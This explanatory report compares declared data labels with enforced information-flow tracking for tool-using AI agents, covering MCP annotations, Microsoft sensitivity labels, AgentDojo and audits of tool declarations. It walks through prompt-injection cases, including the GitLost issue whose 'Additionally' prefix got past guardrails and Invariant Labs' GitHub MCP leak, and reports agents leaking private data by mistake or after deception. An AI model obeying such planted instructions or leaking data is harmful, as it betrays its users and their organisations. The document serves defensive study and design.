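# Declared data labels and enforced information flow tracking for tool-using AI agents

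## Agents, data leaks and two ways of labelling data

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, read a file, post a comment or make a payment. An agent that handles private data, reads text from outsiders and can send messages may pass the private data to the wrong person. This can happen because the model makes a mistake or because an outsider has hidden instructions in the text that the agent reads.

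Information flow control, a technique from computer security, limits such leaks by attaching labels to data. A label records who may read a piece of data (its confidentiality) or how far its source can be trusted (its integrity). Before the agent acts, a program checks the proposed action against the labels. It can then block, for example, an email that would send a secret to someone who isn't permitted to read it.

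There are two ways to label data. A policy may accept a label supplied by the agent, a tool or a document. Or code outside the model may attach labels to data as it enters, carry them through the agent's work and check them before each action, regardless of how the model describes the data.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent acts on that text. The orchestrator, an ordinary program around the model, sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool and its parameters. The model replies with an answer for the user or with a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Only the orchestrator can run the tool, and it can also refuse. After running the tool, it adds the result to the conversation and sends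 the whole conversation back to the model. The model then makes another call or gives a final answer, which ends the loop. The part of the agent that decides on the next call is called the planner.

Every tool result therefore enters the same conversation as the user's request and can influence all later calls. Each call also passes through the orchestrator before it takes effect, so ordinary code can check it there.

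Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. A company such as GitHub runs a server that lists its tools, and any orchestrator that follows the standard can read the list, send calls and receive results. Users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, as the MCP project notes in a post on how servers describe their tools. So the danger of a tool that searches private email depends on what else the agent can do.

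A source is a place where data enters the agent's run, such as a mailbox, a file or a web page. A sink is a place where data leaves the run or causes an effect, such as an outgoing email, a public comment or a bank transfer. One tool can be both a source and a sink. Costa and colleagues give the example of a web search, which brings in text that anyone could have written and may leave traces that outsiders can observe, such as in a website's visitor statistics.

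### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in data that an agent reads, so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attributes the weakness to developers giving the model trusted instructions and outside data as a single input. An email or a web page can contain a sentence phrased as an order, and the model cannot reliably tell it apart from an order by the user.

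The attacker in this scenario needs no access to the agent. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the agent's configuration and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the attacker can only write to some of the sources and observe some of the sinks. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination that makes theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out.

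### The leak from a private GitHub repository

Organisations keep their code on GitHub in repositories, some public and some private. Outsiders can open an issue on a public repository, which is a post that reports a bug or requests a change. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team write plain-language instructions for an agent that starts when some event occurs in a repository. Levi's *GitLost*, a report published by the security company Noma in July 2026, describes how Noma's researchers turned such an agent against its own organisation.

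The researchers attacked a workflow that started whenever a person or an automation assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including the private ones. The attack required no password or programming. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository and disguised it as a request from a vice-president of sales who had just met a customer. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, one item in the issue's list was a question about the contents of a private repository's README, its introductory file. Once GitHub's automation had assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted the contents of both in a comment that anyone could read.

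Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that GitHub had prepared for prompt injection by publishing guidance that recommends minimal permissions and separate jobs for privileged writing. The model's built-in guardrails also blocked the planted instruction when it stood alone. When the researchers put "Additionally" in front of it, the model treated it as the continuation of a task already under way and complied. Noma ran the demonstration on its own repositories, so no real organisation lost data. The workflow had broader permissions than it needed, and the case shows that the attack works on such a configuration, but not how many organisations use one.

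*GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub moved the product from trial to general availability on 28 October 2026. Agents now have read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions make any changes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) adds that these protections do not cover workflows with direct write permission or custom jobs, so much of the protection still depends on how each team configures its workflows.

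A year earlier, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) had documented a similar leak through a different product. A user asked an agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus and was connected to GitHub's MCP server. Following instructions planted in one of the issues, it copied information from the user's private repositories into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move to South America. Nobody had tampered with the tools, and Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code.

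In both attacks the agent used only permissions that its owner had granted. A permission check covers one call at a time, such as whether the agent may read one repository or write to another, and each of these calls was allowed. To catch the leak, a check has to connect the calls and establish that the outgoing text may draw on a private repository and will be posted publicly. Invariant Labs suggested a blunt rule of this type, which limits an agent to one repository per session, but it also blocks harmless work across two public repositories. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* argues that labels allow a finer distinction, letting the agent work freely among public repositories or among private ones and blocking it only when it has read both untrusted and private text and then tries to post publicly.

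Code can stop a leak through the flaw that Noma found, because the orchestrator can block the final call even after the model has followed the planted text. The Next Web described the flaw as one without a code fix. That is fair for the model's tendency to follow planted text, which no patch reliably removes.

### Alex's mailbox

An agent can leak data without an attacker, as an example from Microsoft shows. Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered mail in an inbox. One message, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures, which only Alex and Priya may read. In another, Marco, a curious colleague who is not yet allowed to see the figures, asks for them. One can add a third message, an email from a stranger with hidden instructions to forward Priya's message to the stranger's address. This addition is modelled on an attack that Costa and colleagues describe.

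The agent first calls a tool that reads the mail, and all three messages enter the conversation. The run can then go wrong in two ways. Without being deceived by anyone, the model may include the sales figures in its reply to Marco, trying to be helpful but failing to notice or respect the limit on who may know them. Or it may follow the stranger's instructions and forward Priya's message. A thank-you note to Priya harms nobody, even if it quotes her own figures back to her. The agent uses the same tool to send the reply, the forwarded message and the thank-you note, so a safeguard that only allows or forbids sending is of little use. The safeguard must take into account what the message draws on, who will receive it and, for the forwarded mail, whose idea it was to send it.

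### Declared labels and enforced tracking

A declared label is a label or data class supplied by an agent, a tool or a document, which the policy accepts without checking the path the data has taken. In enforced tracking, code outside the model propagates and checks labels. Microsoft describes this in three steps. First, each piece of data receives labels when it enters the run. Second, anything derived from it receives labels at least as strict as those of its inputs, so a text based on two documents may go only to people who may read both. Third, before each tool call, a policy engine inspects the labels and allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

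| Question | Declared labels | Enforced tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Who asserts the label? | The agent, the tool's server or the document's owner | Somebody labels the data at its source; code works out every later label |
| When? | Before the run, or at the moment of the action | On entry, then at every step of the run |
| What does the policy see? | The proposed call and the declaration | The proposed call and the labels of the data that went into it |
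| What happens if the assertion is false? | The policy decides on the basis of the false label | A false claim by the model changes nothing; a false label at the source spreads to everything derived from it |

Suppose the agent has written the sales figures into its reply to Marco, and company policy requires it to state the class of each outgoing message. If the model labels the reply as routine internal mail, a policy based on declarations lets it through. Under enforced tracking, the orchestrator has recorded that a message restricted to Alex and Priya entered the conversation before the model wrote the reply. Marco is not a permitted reader, so the policy engine blocks the reply or asks Alex, regardless of how the model labels it.

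Simple tracking also blocks harmless replies, because it labels a reply by what the model has read rather than by what the reply says. For example, it stops the agent from politely telling Marco to wait for the official release.

The reliability of a declaration depends on who makes it. An agent's declaration comes from the same model that has just read the stranger's email. If instructions in that email can make the model forward Priya's message, they can also make it declare the message harmless, so the declaration is least reliable during an attack. Even without an attack, a model that overlooked the restriction on the figures will probably overlook it again when it describes its reply.

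The server behind a tool makes its declaration before the agent has read any mail. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the server does this with annotations, which can, for instance, mark a tool as read-only. The stranger's email cannot change an annotation, but a dishonest or careless server can supply a false one. The MCP project classes annotations as hints and tells orchestrators not to trust them unless they trust the server. An annotation also describes the tool in general, so it can indicate that a tool sends messages to the outside world, but not that today's message contains Priya's figures.

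Priya owns her message and knows best what it contains and who should see it. Her declaration can still fail if she forgets to restrict the message or carelessly picks too wide an audience. It also covers only the message she wrote. When the agent condenses that message into two sentences for Marco, no owner has declared a label for the new text. Under a policy that relies on declarations, someone must then label it, usually the agent.

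Enforced tracking closes that gap by passing Priya's restriction on to the summary, but it still needs her declaration. If the mail server delivers her message with a label that allows everyone in the company to read it, the code will carry that label along without error, and Marco will receive the figures. Both approaches therefore start with a declared label, but they differ in what happens to it once the agent begins to work with the data.

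### How AgentDojo counts a successful attack

Researchers often compare safeguards using the AgentDojo benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024). It simulates four settings (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank), each with its own tools and invented data. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The benchmark plants instructions for the injection task in data that the agent will read while doing the user task. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, and pairing each user task with each injection task in the same setting gave 629 test cases. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

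After each run, a fixed piece of code inspects the simulated mailbox, bank account or calendar to check whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues used code instead of a second language model because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the model judging it. The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal was met. An agent that carries out only half of a two-part attack counts as having resisted it. Separate scores record how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, because an agent that refused every call would resist every attack but complete no tasks.

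The attack success rate is normally based on one attempt per case, although a real attacker can often try again. When NIST's researchers repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The rate also covers only goals that an attacker has planted. In Alex's mailbox, it would count the message forwarded to the stranger but not the sales figures sent to Marco.

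## How policies based on declared labels decide

Under a policy based on declared labels, someone first declares a label for a tool, a message or a document. The policy engine then reads the label, finds the rule that applies to it, and allows the tool call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

In an example from the Model Context Protocol project, a user asks an agent to clean up old files. The file tool's server has declared that the tool can destroy data, and a rule requires a person to confirm destructive calls. When the model proposes a deletion, the orchestrator shows the user which files would be deleted and waits for an answer. The policy engine never inspects the tool's code, so if the server had declared the tool harmless, the deletion would have run without confirmation.

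### Declarations by tools

MCP added annotations to its specification in March 2025. The server supplies them along with its list of tools, so the orchestrator has them before the model proposes a call. The annotations consist of a display name and four yes-or-no hints.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the server omits it | What the orchestrator may do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
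| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy data instead of only adding to it | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | True | Check the result for untrusted text |

The defaults are cautious. If a server supplies no hints, the orchestrator should assume that the server's tools change things, may destroy data, are unsafe to repeat and reach the outside world. But many servers ship without annotations, and orchestrators differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. An orchestrator that ignores the defaults treats tools without annotations as safe.

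A hint also covers every use of a tool. A tool that can both read and delete files must be declared destructive, so the user gets a warning even when the agent only needs to read. *SEP-1862* (2025), a Specification Enhancement Proposal for MCP by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums), would have the orchestrator send the server the intended arguments before a call and receive hints for that particular use. This would make the warnings more accurate, but the orchestrator would still have to trust the hints the server sends.

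None of the four hints names a class of data. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) points out that a tool marked as read-only and closed to the outside world could still read passwords from local files. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) notes that a server also has no field for declaring what level of data it is cleared to handle, so the orchestrator cannot compare that level with the data it is about to send.

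Alex's mail tool would have the same hints for the thank-you note to Priya, the sales figures for Marco and the message forwarded to the stranger. A policy that reads only those hints can only interrupt Alex for all three messages or for none.

### Sensitivity hints on results

A draft proposal, SEP-1913, would attach hints to the data that a tool returns. Morrow wrote it with Robert Reichel of OpenAI after their companies found gaps in MCP while using it in production. According to SamMorrowDrums, a server could mark a result as sensitive, private, drawn from the open world or possibly malicious, and could record where it came from. Each item in a mixed search result could have its own marks, and later requests would include the accumulated marks.

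A March 2026 Model Context Protocol post describes how the marks would accumulate. A session's sensitivity can rise but never fall. A yes-or-no mark stays on once it is set, and the record of sources grows with each result. In the mailbox, the server would mark Priya's message as private and the stranger's as coming from outside. After the agent had read both, the session would carry both marks, and a policy engine could stop any outgoing mail or ask Alex about it.

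This comes close to enforced tracking, because code carries the marks forward regardless of what the model writes. But servers still declare the marks, and if a server omits one, the session looks harmless. The marks are also too coarse for the policy engine to tell the harmless note to Priya from the leak to Marco, because "private" does not list Alex and Priya as the permitted readers.

A trial Python library goes further by letting a server declare that a tool handles a named class of data (health records, personal data, financial data or credentials). Kapil Sharma of Microsoft submitted it as kapil8811 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The library includes a policy engine and code that passes the declarations along a chain of tools. Its examples include a simulated clinic with eight annotated tools and a demonstration of leak prevention among several agents.

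SEP-1913 is not part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. The MCP group that discusses annotations listed it as a draft in April 2026. A draft has a sponsor but must still pass review and acceptance. According to the MCP process guide, it becomes final only once it has specification text, a working implementation and a conformance test. In late November 2026, the MCP index of accepted and final proposals did not include it. The discussion group can only make recommendations, and it has not settled whether results should carry annotations at all.

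The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 did not change tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). It does require servers to mark some results, such as tool lists and the contents of resources, as "public" or "private", but this mark only controls whether shared intermediaries may store a copy. The revision also removed sessions from the protocol, making each request independent. If a policy depends on sensitivity accumulating over a run, the orchestrator has to track it.

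### What an untrusted hint is worth

The designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) disagreed about annotations from the beginning. According to the project's account, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers thought annotations would be very useful if they could be trusted, but wondered what an orchestrator could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that orchestrators should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display name. As a compromise, the specification kept annotations as hints and lets each orchestrator decide how far to rely on those from a particular server.

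Defenders of hints reply that an orchestrator often has some information about the server. A company can use hints from its own servers to decide which calls need confirmation, and treat hints from a server found on the internet as informational only. This distinction is reasonable, but few products make it. Most orchestrators treat every installed server as trusted, whoever runs it.

Another reply is that a policy engine can combine hints with other evidence. For example, it might block tools that reach the outside world once a session has touched private data. The hints need not be perfectly reliable if the engine checks them against something else. If an administrator keeps a separate list of tools that can send data out, the engine can apply whichever is stricter, the server's hint or the list. But if the hint is the only evidence that a tool reaches outside, the engine will fail to block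 a tool whose hint is falsely set to indicate that it doesn't.

The project distinguishes hints, which help inform a decision even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which are guarantees and are useful only if they are true. Guarantees should be enforced by the permission system, the network or the environment where the tool runs. For example, to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, a company should cut off the tool's network access instead of relying on a yes-or-no flag.

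An orchestrator can safely become stricter when an unknown server marks a result as private, since a false mark only causes an unnecessary prompt. But sending a result because the server did not mark it leaks private data if the server was wrong. A cautious policy can therefore accept private marks from any server, but treat unmarked results as free to send only when it has reason to trust the server.

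The existing hints are still used only to a limited extent, most commonly for confirmation prompts. No orchestrator lets users filter tools by their annotations. The nearest equivalent is a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users have adopted. The project attributes the uneven uptake partly to a split among users. Developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and prefer to run tools in isolated environments, while large companies want many more annotations than MCP offers.

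### Declarations by agents

An agent can declare the class of a particular message, which a tool's server cannot do in advance. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) build a nuclear licensing system around such declarations in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*. Their Regulatory Context Protocol lets a reactor developer's agent exchange questions and answers with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's agent. Each organisation keeps its documents private, but every message between the two passes through a shared server, which stores it permanently in the official case record.

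Before sending anything, an agent must mark the data with one of four classes:

- Public, which is the default when no other class applies.
- Proprietary, for trade secrets and for commercial or financial information that federal rules protect from disclosure.
- Safeguards Information, which requires special physical and access controls.
- Controlled Unclassified Information, which has security-related handling requirements.

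The shared server routes each message according to its class. It places a proprietary message in the non-public part of the record, provided the agent has supplied a justification for withholding it. An agent must also wait for a responsible officer's signature before submitting proprietary design data. Routine questions and answers need no human approval.

These checks guard mainly against excessive secrecy. An agent has to justify the class "proprietary" but not "public", so the checks don't stop an agent that overlooks a trade secret in a routine answer and marks the answer public.

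Dave and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may still disclose more than it should. They promise that every message will carry a class and that the server will handle the message according to that class, so even an accidental disclosure is logged and subject to access controls. The log helps investigators afterwards, but the access controls help only if the agent chose the right class, because a trade secret marked public goes into the public record.

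They also want data to be assigned a class when it first enters an organisation's private systems, which would leave less to the agent's judgement. But the protocol does not govern what happens inside those systems, and the sending agent still chooses the class of the message it sends.

Dave and colleagues' demonstration is a mock review of fault-detection software for a sodium test facility. The developer's agent answered two questions about software testing and marked both answers proprietary. The regulator's agent then drafted a formal request, marked public, which stated that the two answers had not provided adequate documentation. This disclosure may be harmless, and a human reviewer confirms the technical and legal basis of such a request before it goes out. But Dave and colleagues write that a question referring to proprietary data should inherit the stricter class, and this draft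 did not. Enforced tracking would have kept the draft proprietary until an authorized person lowered its label.

The two agents also declare information about themselves in agent cards, which they read before exchanging messages. An agent card is a machine-readable profile that comes from the Agent2Agent standard for communication between agents. In the nuclear protocol, it lists which side the agent represents, which cases it may work on and how to reach a human supervisor. A receiving agent can use the card to reject a caller that lacks the necessary permission. The class on each message determines who may read it.

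Other schemes place the declaration at different points. *SMCP* (2026), a proposed secure version of MCP, sends a security record with each tool call, with a field for the sensitivity of the data involved. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* proposes a layer above MCP in which the orchestrator decides whether to admit a server and for what level of data. Under plain MCP, a user who connects a server accepts every tool it lists, including any it adds later.

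A language model can also write the tools' declarations. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), the model reads each tool's description and assigns labels for sensitivity, privacy and trust. One example in its instructions rates a tool that reads notes as low in sensitivity but untrusted, because a note may contain malicious text that nobody has reviewed. Another rates a tool that turns on a camera as highly sensitive but trusted, because it returns only a confirmation. This saves manual work, but the model labels each tool from its description alone, so an inaccurate description can lead to a wrong label.

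### Labels on documents

Office software lets the owner of a document declare its label. In Microsoft 365, a company defines and ranks its own sensitivity labels, such as Public, General, Confidential and Highly Confidential. Each file or email can carry one label from the company. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* compares the label to a stamp. The software stores the label as readable text in the file's metadata, so it travels with the file and other programs can act on it.

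A user can choose the label, or the software can apply a default or assign one automatically when the content meets a condition. If a user tries to lower a label, the software by default asks for a reason and records it for administrators to read, but nobody has to approve the change first. Microsoft warns that default and compulsory labels can lead to inaccurate labelling if users receive no training. It has also found labels noticeably less effective when users have more than five main ones to choose from.

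A label may trigger encryption or a watermark, or it may only identify the file, so a label such as "Highly Confidential" does not by itself keep a document away from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check what usage rights the label grants and whether any Copilot rule refers to it.

Microsoft describes two ways a label can restrict Copilot. When a label encrypts a file, Copilot checks whether the user has the right to copy text from it. If the user may only view the file, Copilot can provide a link but not a summary. A company can also write a data loss prevention rule that prohibits Copilot from summarising anything with a given label, encrypted or not, though Copilot may still link to the file.

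Some labels are not available to the policy when it decides. A company can label a Teams workspace as confidential, but the messages in it do not inherit the label, so a Copilot summary of those messages does not show the restriction. Copilot also does not recognise labels on meeting chats or labels from other organisations.

In early 2026 Copilot also failed to respect labels that were in place. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to Microsoft's notice, quoted by Windows Central, the messages had a sensitivity label and the affected company had configured a data loss prevention policy. The problem was first discovered on 21 January. Microsoft attributed it to a code error and deployed a configuration update worldwide.

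The harm was limited because, according to Microsoft, the users had written the emails themselves and nobody gained access to information they were not already allowed to see. But the companies had intended to keep the text away from Copilot altogether. The owners had labelled their mail correctly and the administrators had written the right rule, yet the software did not apply it to two folders.

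A rule that looks for a label will not find one on an unlabeled sensitive document. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a control to keep unlabeled files and emails out of answers by Copilot's Cowork tool if Microsoft's software has already classified their content as sensitive. Microsoft expects to release the control in January 2027.

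Microsoft has also begun to carry labels over to new documents. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, had Copilot turn a highly confidential conversation about an invented company takeover into a Word report, which was automatically labelled Highly Confidential. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have received the highest label found in the data used. Copilot in Word had done something similar since early 2024. As in enforced tracking, the software derives the new label from the sources, without assessing the text afresh.

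### Three agents in Alex's mailbox

Suppose Alex's company requires the agent to declare the permitted audience of every outgoing message. The policy engine allows a message if the declared audience includes the recipient. Otherwise, it refers the message to Alex if the recipient works at the company and blocks it if not.

| Agent | Proposed message | Declared audience | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
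| Honest | Sales figures to Marco | Alex and Priya | Refer to Alex |
| Honest | Request that Marco wait for the official release | Everyone in the company | Allow |
| Mistaken | Sales figures to Marco | Everyone in the company | Allow, and the figures leak |
| Injected | Priya's message to the stranger | The public | Allow, and the figures leak |

If the agent is honest and judges its messages correctly, the policy works well. It allows the request asking Marco to wait, which simple tracking would block, because the agent can declare that the request does not contain the figures.

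The mistaken agent overlooks Priya's restriction, so the policy engine correctly applies its rule to a false statement. Offering more specific audiences would not help, since the agent would still choose among them without knowing about the restriction.

The injected agent has followed the instructions in the stranger's email. To get past the policy, the stranger can add a sentence claiming that Priya's message is a press release. The stranger does not need to know how the company words its declarations, because the model will translate the claim into the required form.

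Declarations from other parties can make up for some of these failures. If the policy engine also reads the mail tool's `openWorldHint`, it can ask Alex to confirm every message. Alex may then notice the stranger's address, but must also approve the thank-you note to Priya and every other harmless reply. After a few dozen prompts, Alex may stop reading them closely.

Priya's own label offers stronger protection. If she marks her message confidential and a working rule keeps confidential mail from the agent, the sales figures never enter the conversation, so neither the mistaken agent nor the injected one can reveal them. But the agent also cannot use her message to write a reply, so Alex has to answer it by hand.

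## How often declarations match behaviour

In Alex's mailbox, the policy engine made the right decision only when the declarations it relied on were true. Declarations can be missing or wrong, and the orchestrator can ignore correct ones. Researchers can count missing declarations by requesting tool lists from servers. To find wrong ones, they must compare each declaration with the tool's code or with what the tool does when it runs. To find ignored ones, they have to read or run the orchestrator.

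### Missing declarations

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) has the largest count of MCP annotations. Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, on 27 July 2026 and asked every server with a remote address for its tools. Of 9,234 such servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the others failed to connect. The servers that responded with tools offered 98,291 in total, and 74.0% of these tools had at least one of MCP's four yes-or-no hints.

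That share depends heavily on one publisher, which runs 1,274 of the servers and supplies 45.0% of the tools, each with all four hints filled in. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% have no annotation and only 30.3% have all four hints. Most of the publisher's tools share one template, which marks them as read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and in contact with the outside world. Identical hints copied onto tens of thousands of tools give a policy engine little information about any one of them.

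Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, so their census shows what servers declare but not whether those declarations are true. It also leaves out servers that users install on their own computers. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) covers some of those. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 registry entries for locally run servers distributed through npm, a package service for JavaScript, and tried to start each one once, without supplying passwords or repairing faults. The 195 that ran offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations.

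The same method gave a lower figure, 41.5%, for a curated set of 24 reference and popular servers, 16 of which ran. Afsar attributes the difference to the reference servers, whose developers usually add annotations. The curated set is small, but the comparison suggests that studies of well-known servers make annotations look more common than they are. In the random draw, 72 servers had annotations on every tool, 122 had none, and no server had them on only some of its tools. Developers seem to decide about annotations once per project instead of tool by tool.

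In a third sample, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools. The share of tools without annotations ranges from 26.0% in the full census to 82.5% in this sample, depending on the servers counted. A missing annotation does little harm if the orchestrator applies MCP's cautious defaults, though the user then gets extra confirmation prompts.

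Declarations are also rare among agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that a user adds to an agent. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. A skill can list tools that the agent may use without asking for confirmation, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header (12.7%) list any. The format has no machine-readable field for declaring access to passwords and other credentials, although 13% of the skills showed evidence of such access.

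### Wrong declarations

Most MCP tools come with a plain-language description for the model. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these descriptions with the tools' code. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, and 17,030 of those tools had a description and code that the researchers could compare.

For each tool, their checker gathered the main function, its helper functions and any calls to sensitive operations, such as sending data over the network. A language model then judged the tool twice. One prompt asked whether the description and the code agreed, and the other asked whether they disagreed, because models tend to favour the answer a question suggests. When the two verdicts differed, a third prompt asked for a comparison of the reasons behind each and a final verdict.

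The checker found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 11.20% of those audited. They came from 775 of the 2,214 servers, about one in three. The most common fault, in 35.40% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. Many of these claims only waste the agent's time, but some concern safety. One tool was described as requiring a user to approve each order to an exchange, but its code submitted orders without asking.

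Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the cases, or about 470 tools. These effects include heavy use of computing resources and changes to stored files, so only some are undisclosed data transfers. The figure also leaves out some tools with hidden side effects, because Shi and colleagues counted each tool once, under its main fault.

One tool's description is "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", but its code uploads the file to an external service. If Priya had sent the sales figures as a PDF and Alex's agent had used this tool to read them, the figures would have left the company without any attack. A policy engine that relied on the description would have treated the call as a local conversion.

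To test the checker, the researchers labelled 400 real tools by hand, half of which it had flagged as inconsistent and half of which it had passed. Its precision was 96.00% (192 of the 200 flagged tools were inconsistent), and its recall was 97.46% (it had flagged 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the sample). The recall figure is inflated because the checker flagged only about one tool in nine overall, so the sample underrepresents the tools it passed. Five of the 200 passed tools were inconsistent. If that share holds for all 15,123 tools that it passed, the checker missed nearly 400, and its recall was closer to 83%. Five errors are too few for a firm estimate, but the true number of inconsistent tools is probably somewhat above the 1,907 it flagged.

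Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, had earlier examined 10,240 servers with a different measure, the share of the code's behaviour that the documentation describes. This share was 100% for 5,303 servers and at least 80% for another 3,544. In the remaining servers, about 13% of the total, a substantial part of the code's behaviour was undocumented. One of them described its GitHub connection as read-only but contained a function that changes user information. Li and colleagues deliberately ignored claims that the code does not fulfil, so their figure leaves out the most common fault in the later study.

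Both studies tested written descriptions, not MCP's hints. They show that developers often describe tools inaccurately, but they don't measure how often a tool marked as read-only changes something.

For skills, Pandey and colleagues compared each skill's declared list of tools with what its files enable an agent to do. Of the 770 skills with a list, 59% had a list that left something out, 39% had one that included something unnecessary, and 22% had one that matched. The first two groups overlap by 157 skills. The lists most often left out the ability to run system commands and to send data over the network. In test runs, 91 of the 770 skills used at least one ability that a list could have named, and 54 of those used at least one that their list left out.

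These errors have different effects because the list grants permission without restricting anything. If an author leaves out a tool, the agent can still use it but must ask for confirmation as usual. If the author lists a tool the skill does not need, the agent can use that tool without asking. The measurements come from a scanner built by Metano Labs, where three of the researchers work, and no outside party has checked its results. A language model inferred most of the abilities by reading the files, so the percentages are less certain than a count of missing fields.

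### Privacy statements and observed data flows

Long before agents existed, researchers compared declarations with behaviour in Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills. These studies mostly found that developers requested more permissions than they needed, according to Pandey and colleagues. Those platforms blocked apps from using permissions that had not been requested. A missing permission broke the app, and developers had little reason to avoid requesting too many. The list in an agent skill does not restrict what the skill can use, which helps explain why authors more often declare too little.

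Privacy labels on mobile apps are a closer parallel, because an app works the same whatever is on its label. Since the end of 2020, Apple has required developers to declare on an app's store page what data the app collects. For *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) opened 1,687 apps from the German App Store and recorded the data they sent before anyone touched the screen. At least 276 of the apps, about one in six, sent data that their developers had not declared, and normal use could have revealed more. In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) also found apps that contacted known tracking companies although their developers had declared no data collection.

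AudAgent (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) is a tool that makes this comparison for AI agents while they run. It first uses several language models to turn a company's privacy policy into a structured list. Each entry gives a type of data, how and why the company collects it, who may receive it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent keeps an entry only if enough of the models agree on it, which meant three out of four in the researchers' test. It then searches the agent's network traffic for personal data and compares each transfer with the list. It can show the user a violation or block the transfer.

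In one demonstration, a user asked an agent to search for a friend named Bob and complete his contact details. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the agent to process Bob's data, but the user had added a rule against giving personal email addresses to outside tools. When the agent put his email address into a web search, AudAgent flagged the call.

The researchers also tested how agents handle US Social Security numbers without AudAgent's protection. They built four agents on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. None of the four companies' privacy policies contained an explicit safeguard for these numbers. All four agents refused to enter a number into a web search tool. The researchers then falsely described the search tool as one that saved text to a file. The Claude and Gemini agents entered the number, the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and only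 the GPT-4o agent refused. The test covers one type of data and four agents, so it does not show how often agents break privacy policies in ordinary use.

AudAgent can only check data that it recognises. On 100 test prompts it found 75% of the labelled personal data, and on 100 samples from a harder collection it found 52%. It looks for types of data such as email addresses and Social Security numbers, so it would not recognise Priya's sales figures. A privacy policy may also permit a transfer that the user would object to, so an agent can comply with the policy and still send data to the wrong person.

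### Correct declarations that orchestrators ignore

Even when a server truthfully marks a tool as destructive, the label may not change what the orchestrator does. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined 41 popular open-source orchestrators, of which 25 were finished applications and 16 were toolkits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced an ordinary tool call through each program's code under default settings. A second coding agent from another company repeated the work for 20 of the programs and reached the same result each time.

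| What happens by default before an ordinary tool call | Applications | Toolkits |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |
| The program asks a person | 7 | 0 |
| The program decides from the tool's annotations | 1 | 0 |
| A language model decides | 1 | 0 |

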